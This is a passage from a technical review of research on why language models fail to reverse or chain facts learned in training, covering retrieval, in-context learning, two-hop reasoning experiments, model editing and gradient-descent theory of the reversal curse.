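| Who taught Aristotle? | Yes | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | No | Wrong |

Only the last condition tests latent learning. Correctly answering the forward question without the fact in the prompt confirms that the weights hold the fact, and correctly answering the reverse question with the fact in the prompt confirms that the model can reverse it. A model that does both has the knowledge and the ability that the last question requires.

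To test this prediction, the researchers created 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. This gave 20,000 forward facts, and the training data included the reverse of all but 200 of them. An eighth of the training examples stated a fact in both directions, which gave the model practice at reversing facts in context. The model, a small transformer trained from scratch, could recall the 200 forward facts whose reverses were left out, and it could reverse them when they were in its prompt. When the facts were not in the prompt, it scored close to zero on the reverse questions.

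The 2023 experiments may have included too few facts in both orders to teach a general rule about reversal. Here, 99% of the facts appeared in both orders, and reversal still did not generalize to the rest.

Another task shows the same failure without any change of order. The researchers generated 4,096 codebooks, each of which pairs each of 40 input symbols with an output symbol. Some training documents listed all the pairs in a codebook, some used the codebook to encode a message, and some did both. For some codebooks, the researchers left certain pairs out of every encoded message, so the model saw those pairs only in the lists.

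The model learned to recite the complete lists. It could encode new messages from memory using pairs it had practised, and it could use unpractised pairs when the list was in its prompt. But when it had to encode a message from memory using only unpractised pairs, its accuracy was close to zero. Its weights held these pairs in a form that worked for reciting the list but not for encoding. More varied text might reduce this failure, because the lists all had the same format, and Allen-Zhu and Li made facts usable in questions by varying the text that stated them.

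The maze task is closest to the original rat experiments. Each simulated maze contained 20 objects, of which 15 served as goals during training. The agent often passed the other five but never had to find them. When tested on those five, it did much worse than on the trained goals, though it sometimes found one by exploring.

One version of the maze task used next-token prediction on text records of the best routes. The other used reinforcement learning from images, with an extra objective that made the agent reconstruct what it saw so that it could not ignore the unused objects. Agents in both versions had trouble with the new goals. The difficulty is therefore not unique to next-token prediction, but mazes differ too much from sentences to show that language models have trouble for the same reason.

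### Retrieving the original text

If a model can use a fact in its prompt but not from its weights, a system could store the original documents and add the relevant one to the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences. They tested it with oracle retrieval, meaning that they knew which document contained the answer and gave it to the model. In most tasks they also included irrelevant documents, for a total of three to seven. The model received retrieved documents during both training and testing, but it was not trained to predict their text.

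With retrieval, accuracy on the held-out reversals and the unpractised codebook pairs rose from near zero to a high level. Retrieval puts the fact in the prompt, which turns the last condition in the Plato example into the one above it. Irrelevant documents alone did not help with the reversals, and training on much larger batches without retrieval did not help with either task, so the gain came from the content of the retrieved document.

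Retrieval also improved the maze results, but they remained far below the results for trained goals. Answering a reverse question requires finding one name in the retrieved text, while an agent in a maze has to turn a record of an earlier journey into a long series of moves towards a different goal.

The model needed both the right document and practice using its context. When the researchers removed the training examples that stated a fact in both directions, the model with retrieval scored only about 12% on the held-out reversals. On the codebooks, it scored about 6% without comparable examples. The retrieved documents gave the model many chances to learn how a document in context bears on a later question, but these did not make up for the missing examples. The semantic hierarchy also lacked clear examples of this kind, which the researchers think explains why retrieval helped less there.

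Ordinary text contains many passages that state something and then use it a few sentences later. This may be why large pretrained models can reverse facts in a prompt without special training. If so, the ability to use context flexibly also depends on the training data.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that oracle retrieval leaves out the problem of finding the right document. Finding it may be easy for a simple reversal, because a search for "Aristotle" would find "Plato taught Aristotle". It is harder when a question combines facts, because a search based on the question's wording could miss the document about the bridge entity, which the question doesn't name.

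### How flexibly models use a prompt

Small models do not always reverse a fact correctly, even when it is in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes an "in-context reversal curse" in small models similar to GPT-2. The prompt states "The son of Michael is John" and continues with "The father of John is". The model fails if it gives "John" a higher probability than "Michael". By contrast, Berglund and colleagues found almost perfect reversal in the smallest GPT-3, but their prompts included three worked examples of the task.

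Small models can also fail to use a passage that contains the answer. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model with such a passage in its prompt gave an exactly matching answer to only 14.6% of the questions classed as unknown to it. Counting correct answers in the wrong format would raise this to about 21%. In most of the failures, the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

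Larger models benefit much more from having the facts in the prompt. *ListQA* (2026) tests models on questions whose answers are lists of facts, with and without the source Wikipedia page. Adding the page improved every model's score far more than reasoning did. For the strongest models, it nearly closed the gap in scores between simple lists and more complex ones. Smaller models still had trouble organising the facts when given the page.

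Models score lower when the prompt contains an unfamiliar body of knowledge. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,899 tasks based on 500 texts that experts wrote or collected, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented drone system. Ten leading models from 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the texts, a model solved less than 1%. All ten models have since been superseded, so these scores don't measure the best current systems.

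The scoring also makes these results look worse than they are. A task counted as solved only if the answer met every criterion, and tasks averaged 16.6 criteria. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. Still, Dou and colleagues found that more than half of each model's failures involved ignoring relevant parts of the text, and at least 60% involved misusing them.

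Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found a failure similar to the codebook result when models learned the information from the prompt. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models a long sequence of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares. As the sequence grew longer, the models' hidden states for neighbouring words became more similar, showing that they had learned the layout. The researchers then gave examples of a rule in the prompt, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked the models to apply it to a new word, which they struggled to do.

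Models with up to 27 billion parameters did poorly at this, although their hidden states encoded the grid. Accuracy was usually much higher when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, and some models then exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash were almost perfect with the coordinates. Without the coordinates, both Gemini models and two GPT-5 models had some success when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. A model can therefore hold information from its prompt in a form it cannot use for a new task. The prompt's advantage seems greatest when the text states a fact outright, as in the celebrity experiment, and smaller when the model must infer a structure from examples.

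Finetuning can even work better than prompting when the task is to learn a pattern from many examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) showed 18 open models strings generated by an artificial grammar, either in the prompt or through finetuning. They tested whether the models gave higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to strings with a single error. Finetuning did better in most models. When they changed the grammar's rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the grammar closest to the original.

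Results from the prompt also varied greatly between models and were worst when the strings used tokens that are rare in pretraining, which fits the effect of nonsense names on the celebrity facts. Lampinen and colleagues had earlier found a related pattern when they taught Gemini an invented procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions. With few examples, prompting generally worked better than finetuning, but adding more examples barely changed the prompting results, while finetuning kept improving. Gradient training is good at extracting a rule that many examples share. Such a rule is not enough to answer a reverse question about a single fact, because the answer appears in one relation to one entity and other facts can't supply it.

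## Combining facts that were learned in separate sentences

A reverse question requires a link that no training sentence directly strengthens. Some other questions require only links that training did strengthen, but they require two in a row. Suppose a model has trained on these facts in separate documents:

- Russ is married to Hay.
- Hay was born in Showing.

Someone then asks, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" This is a two-hop question, and Hay is the bridge entity. Both steps, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing, follow the order of the training sentences, so direction can't explain a failure. But in the training text, the name "Hay" appeared just before "was born in", while here the model has to work it out internally.

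The hard case is the immediate answer, because writing "Russ is married to Hay" first would put the name in context.

### Failures in 2024

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) finetuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 such chains about invented characters. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, to give the models practice at combining facts. For the other 243, it included only questions about the single facts, each in 30 phrasings. The bridge entities in these chains therefore never served as bridges in training.

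The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the 243 new two-hop questions when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For two of the models, the researchers also compared the loss on the correct city with the loss on a random city from the test set. These losses were nearly identical throughout training, so there was no sign of a weak association that accuracy alone would miss.

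The order of a transformer's layers does not seem to fully explain the failure. The model can use Hay to look up Showing only if the layers that hold the second fact come after those that hold the first. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 by training the first facts into its lower layers and the second facts into higher ones. This did not help, and neither did an extra training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity partway through the network. The model learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

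Accuracy rose above chance when both facts always appeared in the same training document. There, "Russ" comes before "Showing", so the model can learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ" without using Hay.

Llama 3 could also answer some two-hop questions when the facts were in its prompt, but many models find chaining facts hard even then. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* tested newly pretrained models on prompts with three birth years, three statements that each gave two people the same birth year, and a question. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. They scored about 50%, and lost most of this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the chaining itself, wherever the facts are held.

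### Storing each fact twice

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data included many two-hop sentences, but the researchers presented 5% of the facts only as single statements.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data but answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about the other 95% of facts. When training continued for around fifty times as long, accuracy on these questions became almost perfect, a late improvement known as grokking. Accuracy on questions about the 5% was still zero after 2 million steps.

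To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced hidden states in the network one at a time and checked which replacements changed the answer. The lower layers recalled the first fact and passed on the bridge entity, and the upper layers recalled the second fact. The model therefore needed another copy of the second fact in its upper layers. Training favored storing a copy there only if some two-hop sentence used the fact as its second step. For the 5%, the model still found the bridge entity, but its upper layers did not hold the second fact.

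When the researchers made the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, the model slowly learned to answer these questions too. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, supports the same explanation with a different method. It measured how the amount models can learn grows with their size, and the results fit the hypothesis that a model must learn every fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but not to answer them with written reasoning. Research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern in large pretrained models, which often identify the bridge entity correctly but fail to use it in their higher layers.

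Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age, and this task did not have the same problem. After long training, the model could compare entities using facts that had never appeared in a comparison. It looked up both ages in parallel in the same layers, so it needed only one stored copy of each.

### Two separate worlds of facts

Wang and colleagues trained their model to predict only the final entity of each sentence, whereas language models train on every token. Zhang and Chen tested whether this difference matters. They invented two worlds with 500 entities each and no facts connecting them. Both worlds use the same 50 relations, and each entity has ten facts. Sentences have a fixed form, which for the example above would be:

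- Hay 's birthplace is Showing .
- Russ 's spouse 's birthplace is Showing .

Every model was trained on all 10,000 single facts and on 10,000 two-hop sentences about the first world. The main test used two-hop questions about the second world. The models had learned every fact needed to answer these questions, but no training sentence had used an entity from the second world as a bridge.

The researchers trained each model with two different losses. Writing the two-hop sentence as a 's r₁ 's r₂ is c, the answer-only loss is

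L = − log p(c | a 's r₁ 's r₂ is)

The full next-token loss averages this term with the terms for the other six predicted tokens, including the final full stop. One of the six is "birthplace", which the model has to predict after "Russ 's spouse 's", although any of Hay's ten relations could come next.

Neither an ordinary eight-layer transformer nor two looped transformers ever answered more than 1.2% of the second-world questions correctly under either loss. The looped transformers run the same four layers twice so that both steps can use one copy of the facts. All these models failed just as badly when trained to predict only the answer, so training on every token can't have caused their failure.

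### Passing on the bridge as a word

Zhang and Chen then built a family of looped models called Baton, which pass the bridge entity to the second loop in the form of a word. At its input, a transformer represents each token by a vector called an embedding. After the first loop, Baton takes the probabilities q that a hidden state h gives to possible next tokens, and averages the embeddings W of those tokens accordingly:

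φ(h) = Σᵥ q(v | h) Wᵥ

If almost all the probability is on "Hay", the result is close to the embedding of "Hay". The second loop can then retrieve Hay's birthplace almost as if the name had been in the text.

With the answer-only loss, two of the three Baton variants reached 99–100% on the second world and stayed near that level. The third peaked at 85% and then declined. This happened because it could copy answers to single facts from the first loop, so training no longer exercised the recall that two-hop questions need.

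The researchers also passed on the hidden state directly, without converting it into an embedding. Accuracy on the second world then stayed near zero, although the first loop still identified the right bridge in at least 99.9% of cases. The model had identified the right entity and had learned the fact about it, but could not recall the fact from the hidden state. The fact was tied to its training context in a very specific way, since the model could recall it only when the entity was supplied in the form it had in the training text.

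Other designs may not need this conversion. Wang and colleagues trained their shared-weight model on 12.6 two-hop sentences per single fact, compared with two in the first world here. With four instead of two, the plain looped model trained with the answer-only loss answered all the new first-world questions, but never more than 7.2% of the second-world questions.

The results for the other looped model, DiscoLoop, are also disputed. Its developers report that it answers such questions almost perfectly, but Zhang and Chen could not reproduce this in 32 runs. In the runs they examined, the second loop copied the answer the first had already predicted. When they blocked this copying, accuracy rose to 97% and 100% in two runs that used the developers' simpler sentence format.

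### Training on the answer or on every token

The full next-token loss hurt all three Baton variants. One variant's accuracy fell from 100% to zero because it computed the bridge entity at the same position where it now had to predict the next relation. The most successful variant avoids this conflict by computing the bridge in a separate set of hidden states with no prediction target, but its accuracy on the second world still peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49% by the end of training.

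Ordinary training tells the model which token came next, even where the preceding text allows several. If e is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, the gradient with respect to the logits is q − e. Zhang and Chen split it into three parts:

q − e = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − e)

Here p_train is how often each token follows the same text in the training set, and p_ref comes from a predictor that treats all entities alike. After "Russ 's spouse 's", p_ref gives each of Hay's ten relations a probability of one tenth. The last part of the gradient is noise from the particular training sentence. The middle part pushes the model towards memorising which relations the training set happens to contain. Using p_train as the target removes the noise, and using p_ref removes both parts.

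The table shows accuracy on the second world, averaged over six runs. The "relation target" requires "birthplace" after "Russ 's spouse 's".

| Training targets | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, as written | 78% | 49% |
| Every token, using p_train | 93% | 73% |
| Every token, using p_ref | 93% | 58% |
| As written, without the relation target | 96% | 61% |
| Using p_ref, without the relation target | 100% | 99% |
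| Answer only | 99% | 99% |

Removing the noise raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Also removing the pressure to memorise didn't help further. The decline therefore doesn't depend on chance features of the training set. With the p_ref targets, dropping the relation target alone prevented the decline, but with ordinary targets this helped much less. The relation target may matter outside this experiment, because writers often describe someone and then immediately add something about that person.

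The model still remembered the facts as its performance declined. It answered every question about a single fact from the second world, and the first loop usually still found the bridge entity. But the model lost the ability to use the bridge for the second step, so supplying the right bridge raised accuracy by at most 18 points. Zhang and Chen don't know how the relation target causes this, and none of their changes to the optimiser settings reliably stopped it.

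These results don't yet justify expecting the same decline in large language models. The Baton models have about 3.4 million parameters, saw each sentence 3,000 times and learned one sentence pattern for two-hop facts. Real text varies much more and rarely repeats so often. The contrast between the losses also depends on how the models encode token order. With rotary embeddings, another standard method, four of six answer-only runs also declined, and the final average was 82%.

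The second world is also an extreme case. A pretraining corpus contains many phrases like "the capital of the country where she was born", so many real entities have served as bridges in the training data.

### When models do combine separate facts

Balesni and colleagues found that a model could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. They finetuned Llama 3 on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and asked who created that language, or when it was released. Because Nadia is invented, no document could have linked her to the creator of Scala. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It immediately answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with almost none when both facts were invented.

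The researchers don't explain the difference. The need for two copies of each fact might explain it, because the model may already have used the facts about Scala as second steps during pretraining.

Newer models are much better at combining real facts. According to the LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4. Gemini 3 Pro also correctly answered 34% of questions that chain three facts. Nobody can check how often training texts stated these facts together, so the models may have memorized some of the answers.

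Other experiments test whether models can reason out of context to conclusions that the training data never states. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German". The test prompt named a chatbot and asked it a question, and the model had to respond as that chatbot would. Training included no examples of these seven chatbots' replies. When each description had a single wording, repeated 300 times, the largest GPT-3 scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it scored 17%. Varied wording made the facts more usable, as it had in the biography experiments.

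In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with the description of Pangolin. The best model averaged 9% across tasks, but scores differed widely between them. With one prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the questions that called for it, which required combining the two facts.

Low success rates can still have large effects. Berglund and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to reward a model for positive film reviews and, much more strongly, for writing in German. The prompt addressed the model as Pangolin but did not mention German. The model finetuned on descriptions of Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time after 500 steps. A model finetuned without those descriptions never found the larger reward.

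### Facts that many examples imply

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between five cities, given names like "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model then answered questions about the five cities without writing out any reasoning. It correctly identified the real city, such as Paris, 56% of the time. When it had to choose a typical food of the city from options that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

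Other models were trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions and could then often write a definition, such as x + 14. They could also work out an input from an output, although the training examples always gave the input first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the functions are simple and the models can already invert them. A model that has identified a function as x + 14 can find the input by subtracting 14, but it cannot compute an invented celebrity's description from the name. In another task, models were trained only on whether sums of hidden variables, each 0 or 1, were odd or even. They gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

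Finetuning worked better on every task than putting the examples in the prompt, even with 200 examples, though the researchers had chosen tasks that would demonstrate learning from finetuning. Finetuning may work so well here because of the number of examples. About 5,000 training examples concerned each unknown place, and treating City 50337 as Paris makes all the examples about that city easier to predict. By contrast, linking Russ to Showing does not help a model predict either "Russ is married to Hay" or "Hay was born in Showing". There is also a proof that a simplified transformer does not chain together links it learned separately.

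Models can also learn to carry out procedures they have only read. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) first trained models on the code of 100 invented programs and worked examples of running them. They then trained the models on the code of 100 more programs, without examples. Finally, they asked the models for the output of these later programs without showing the code. Qwen3-14B was right 37% of the time on average. With only one of the two training stages, accuracy ranged from negligible to low.

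Training on one program's code in the second stage worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples of running it. The stages could also be reversed, so that practice on some programs let the model use others whose code it had already read. Models were more accurate when they wrote out the intermediate steps, but could sometimes give the result without them.

### What the successes rule out

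These results refute the strict claim that a model can retrieve a fact only in its training context. No training document described what people eat in City 50337, linked an invented person to the creator of Scala or gave the output of a program from the second group. A 20% success rate is enough to show that such answers are possible, unless guessing or memorisation explains it, and the controls in these experiments make both explanations implausible.

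The weak claim only predicts that retrieval gets worse as a question departs further from the training text, and several of the same experiments support it. When asked in a new way, even the smallest models in *Taken out of context* could state what each chatbot does. Acting on a description was much harder, and it was harder still when the model had to find the description through the company's name. In the Scala experiment, the model answered 20% of the two-hop questions. It knew the real facts about 65% of the time, so it could have answered up to about that share if it had combined them freely. Cook and colleagues found that models ran programs more reliably when the code was in the prompt.

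## Why gradient descent can store a fact in one direction only

A sentence such as "Alice's husband is Bob" links two people, so it may seem odd that training on it should strengthen the link from Alice to Bob and leave the link from Bob to Alice untouched. The reason is easiest to see in a model small enough to work through by hand. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyse a model that reads one token and predicts the next. If x and y are the embeddings of two tokens, the logit of y after x, meaning the score that the model gives y, is

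l(y | x) = xᵀ Θ y

The matrix Θ contains all the weights that training can change. The model turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total:

p(y | x) = exp(l(y | x)) / Σᵥ exp(l(v | x))

This model is bilinear because the logit is linear in x and linear in y. The simplest version gives every token a one-hot embedding, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the token's own position. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector on each side picks out one entry, so the logit of B after A is the number in row A and column B. The logit of A after B is the number in row B and column A, which can change independently of the first.

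### One training step by hand

When y follows x in the training text, a gradient step of size η changes the weights from Θ to

Θ + η x (y − Σᵥ p(v | x) v)ᵀ

The bracket is the right next token minus the mixture of tokens the model currently predicts. Multiplying by x puts this correction in the row of the token the model has just read.

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B, C and D, all weights start at zero, and the only training text is A followed by B. The model initially gives every token a probability of 0.25. With a step size of 1, the correction is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for B and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for each of the others. The table shows the weights after this step.

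| Token read | A next | B next | C next | D next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of B after A has risen from 25% to 48%, and a second step would raise it to 65%. After B, every token still has a probability of 25%. More training on this text never changes that, because every update changes only A's row. In a longer text, the model would also have to predict the token after B, so B's row would change, but only to make that token more likely.

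Other facts stated in both orders don't help either. Training on C followed by D and on D followed by C changes rows C and D, which the model doesn't use when it reads B. This fits the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues in which a model trained on the reverses of 99% of its facts still could not produce the remaining reverses.

Forcing Θ to be symmetric would give every forward link a matching backward link, but most sentences can't be reversed. Zhu and colleagues warn that a symmetric training objective could teach a model nonsense such as "tall is John".

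### Embeddings that overlap slightly

Language models usually have more tokens than their embeddings have coordinates, so the embeddings can't all be one-hot. They can still be nearly orthogonal, meaning the dot product of any two is close to zero. Two random unit vectors with a thousand coordinates typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in magnitude.

If the embeddings overlap slightly, some of the correction leaks into other rows. In the four-token example, suppose all embeddings have length 1 and every pair has a dot product of 0.05. After one step, the logits following A are 0.71 for B and −0.24 for the others. The logits following B are 5% of these, or 0.036 for B and −0.012 for A, C and D, because B's embedding has a dot product of 0.05 with A's. The leak therefore makes B slightly more likely to follow itself and gives A no advantage over C or D.

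Zhu and colleagues prove a general version for random embeddings. Their training data contains many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. Writing L for the training loss, L_rev for the loss on the missing reverse statement and t for training time, they show that with high probability

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where ε is close to zero if the embeddings have enough coordinates. With ε = 0.01, a thousandfold fall in the training loss would allow the reverse loss to fall by at most 7%. The result also holds when training starts from pretrained weights, as long as the model's first predictions about the new pairs are close to uniform. In this simple model, at least, finetuning has the same one-sided effect as training from scratch.

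To guarantee the result with 90% probability at ε = 0.1, the proof requires about five trillion coordinates for a vocabulary of only four tokens. But when the researchers trained transformers whose embeddings had far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary had tokens, the embeddings stayed nearly orthogonal and the models still failed to reverse facts.

### A transformer with one layer

Zhu and colleagues also analyse three-token sentences in a transformer with one attention layer. Each sentence has the form "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows are tokens for a relation and its inverse. In this model the arrow, which is the last token read, does not attend to itself, so all the attention goes to the entity before it. The prediction therefore depends on a single row of a weight matrix, and each training step changes that row just as in the four-token example. With enough training, the probability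 of a trained answer approaches 1, but the probability of a reverse answer missing from the training data never exceeds 1/M, where M is the size of the vocabulary. Jeon and colleagues derive the same asymmetry for two-token texts, where the model can attend only to A when it predicts B.

The same argument covers chains of facts. Training on "A → B" raises the weight for B in A's row, and training on "B → C" raises the weight for C in B's row, but neither raises the weight for C in A's row. So if the two facts appear only in separate sentences, the probability of C in answer to an indirect question about A also stays at or below 1/M. This theoretical result parallels the failures on two-hop questions. The model avoids the problem if it writes down B first, because each step then uses a trained row.

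A serious weakness of the proof is that its model's predictions don't depend on the arrow. The model would answer B to both the direct and the indirect question about A. It can't learn that one arrow means the inverse of the other, so its failure is weak evidence about a model that can.

Experiments with larger models fill some of this gap. The researchers trained 24-layer GPT-2-style transformers on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. After 3,000 passes through the data, the models predicted the trained sentences almost perfectly but did no better than uniform guessing on the reverses left out of training. The result was the same with 12 or 48 layers, names of up to three tokens, and other ways of encoding word order.

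All these entities had arbitrary names. In another version of the chain experiment, the three entities in each chain instead shared a distinctive token, like a common surname. The models could then answer new indirect questions, because the shared token shows which entities belong together.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

About two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers, also known as multilayer perceptron layers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) describe such a layer as a lookup table. Leaving out constant terms, its output for a hidden state x is

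FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each kᵢ is a key, and vᵢ is its value. The function f replaces negative numbers with zero. The more closely the hidden state matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to its output.

The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer language model and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students identified a recurring pattern in the texts for every key, such as ending in a range of times or being about television shows. In the upper layers, a key's value tended to rank highly the token that came next in the text that activated the key most. That token ranked first in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

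The gradient step in the bilinear model has the same form, with the token just read as the key and the correction to the prediction as the value. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent works as a key-value system over its training examples. Training on "The capital of Peru is Lima" would then store a key that matches text about the capital of Peru, with a value that makes "Lima" a more likely prediction. A question that starts from Lima would match no key, because training stored Lima only as a value.

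Geva and colleagues found that in a real model, however, a typical text activates hundreds of keys per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. The patterns that activated the keys were also mostly phrases and topics, not facts about particular people. The evidence that the lookup runs from preceding text to next token is much stronger than the evidence that each fact has its own key.

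### Changing a fact in one direction

Model editing gives a more direct test, because it changes one chosen fact inside a trained model. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) describes ROME, a widely used method, as writing a new key-value pair into a feed-forward layer. The key comes from the subject of the fact, and *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) explains that ROME computes it by placing various pieces of text before the sentence to be edited. If facts work like entries in a one-way table, the model should recall the edited fact when the prompt is reworded but not when it is reversed.

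Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*. One of their edits makes Paris the capital of England. The forward prompt is "Paris is the capital of", and the reverse question is what the capital of England is. The table shows the percentage of edits that Llama 3 8B recalled. AlphaEdit is a newer method of the same kind as ROME. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt with some worked examples.

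| Editing method | Edited statement | Paraphrase | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 96.4% | 90.0% | 0.3% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 92.7% | 0.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 91.4% | 0.9% |
| IKE | 98.0% | 93.5% | 51.8% |

The researchers kept only edits for which the model already knew the original answer to the reverse question, such as London. As in the celebrity experiments, competing answers could hide a weak backward link, so the researchers also measured the probability of the new answer. With most methods that changed the weights, that probability stayed the same or fell. Even with the edit in the prompt, the model gave the old answer in most of the cases where it failed.

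Yes-or-no questions gave higher scores. After a ROME edit, the model answered yes 34.9% of the time when asked whether the new reverse statement was true. This is weak evidence of a backward link. The researchers had removed every case in which the unedited model answered yes, so the score started at zero, and anything that made the model's answers less stable would have raised it.

ROME's failure is also partly due to its design, since it takes its key from the subject and installs no other. The finetuning result is better evidence about gradient descent, which could have changed the weights to store the fact in both directions but did not. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds a case in which the architecture does allow both directions. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, yet an edit fitted to one key can still fail when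 the question comes from the other side of the statement. The paper's remedy is to install keys from both sides.

### Which solution gradient descent favours

Many sets of weights can fit the same training sentences, and some of them would also let the model answer the reverse questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) examine which of these sets gradient descent tends to reach.

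Their one-layer transformer differs from the earlier one in a detail that turns out to be important. An attention layer passes information through a value matrix and then through an output matrix. Zhu and colleagues merged these into a single matrix, while Ma and colleagues train them separately, as real transformers do. They build on a theorem from *Generalization or Hallucination?* by Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025). It states that when training continues for long enough, the product W of the two matrices tends, apart from its overall size, towards a solution of this problem:

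minimise ‖W‖∗, with every right answer scoring at least 1 more than every wrong answer

The nuclear norm ‖W‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of W, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of its independent directions. A matrix whose rows repeat a few patterns has a lower nuclear norm than one with equally large entries whose rows follow many unrelated patterns.

Suppose we train the model on sentences such as "Alice's husband is Bob" for N married couples. The rows of W correspond to input names and the columns to predicted names, so W has four blocks. We omit one more row, for the relation.

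| Name read | Scores for wives' names | Scores for husbands' names |
|---|---|---|
| A wife's | f (herself) | l (her husband) |
| A husband's | g (his wife) | m (himself) |

Each letter is the extra weight that the matching name receives compared with the other names in its block. Forward training requires l to be at least 1. A correct reverse answer needs g to be above zero, because at g = 0 all the wives' names have the same score. The largest part of the nuclear norm is N − 1 copies of

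√( f² + g² + l² + m² + 2 | fm − gl | )

When the model trains only on forward sentences, f and m can both be zero. Setting f = m = 0 and l = 1 reduces the expression to 1 + |g|, which is smallest at g = 0. Ma and colleagues prove that the same holds for the full problem, so the model gives every wife the same reverse score. Training the two matrices separately is therefore not enough to avoid the reversal curse.

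### How identity statements fill the missing block

The researchers then add sentences that map each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They call these an identity bridge, a device that other researchers had first proposed for two-hop questions. The new sentences require f and m to be at least 1. Setting f, l and m to 1 turns the expression into

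√( 3 + g² + 2 | 1 − g | )

This equals 2.24 at g = 0, 2.06 at g = 0.5 and 2 at g = 1, and rises again beyond that. The smallest value now comes from filling in the reverse block with g = 1. Bob's row then has the same pattern as Alice's, so one pattern is enough for the couple, whereas g = 0 requires two.

If training adjusted a single merged matrix, gradient descent would instead favour the smallest sum of squared weights, f² + g² + l² + m², which is lowest at g = 0 whatever the other three values are. Merging the matrices therefore removes the pressure toward a nonzero g that makes the identity statements work.

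The model also has to answer "Alice" and not "Bob" when someone asks for Bob's wife. For this, Ma and colleagues assume that the embedding of "wife" is the negative of the embedding of "husband", and that the embedding of the identity relation is zero. Training on "husband" makes the model raise the scores of husbands' names and lower those of wives' names. The embedding of "wife" has the opposite sign, so it raises the scores of wives' names and lowers those of husbands' names. The table shows the scores from one matrix that meets all the training requirements, leaving out constants that don't affect the answer.

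| Prompt | Alice | Other wives | Bob | Other husbands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of Alice | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Husband of Alice | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
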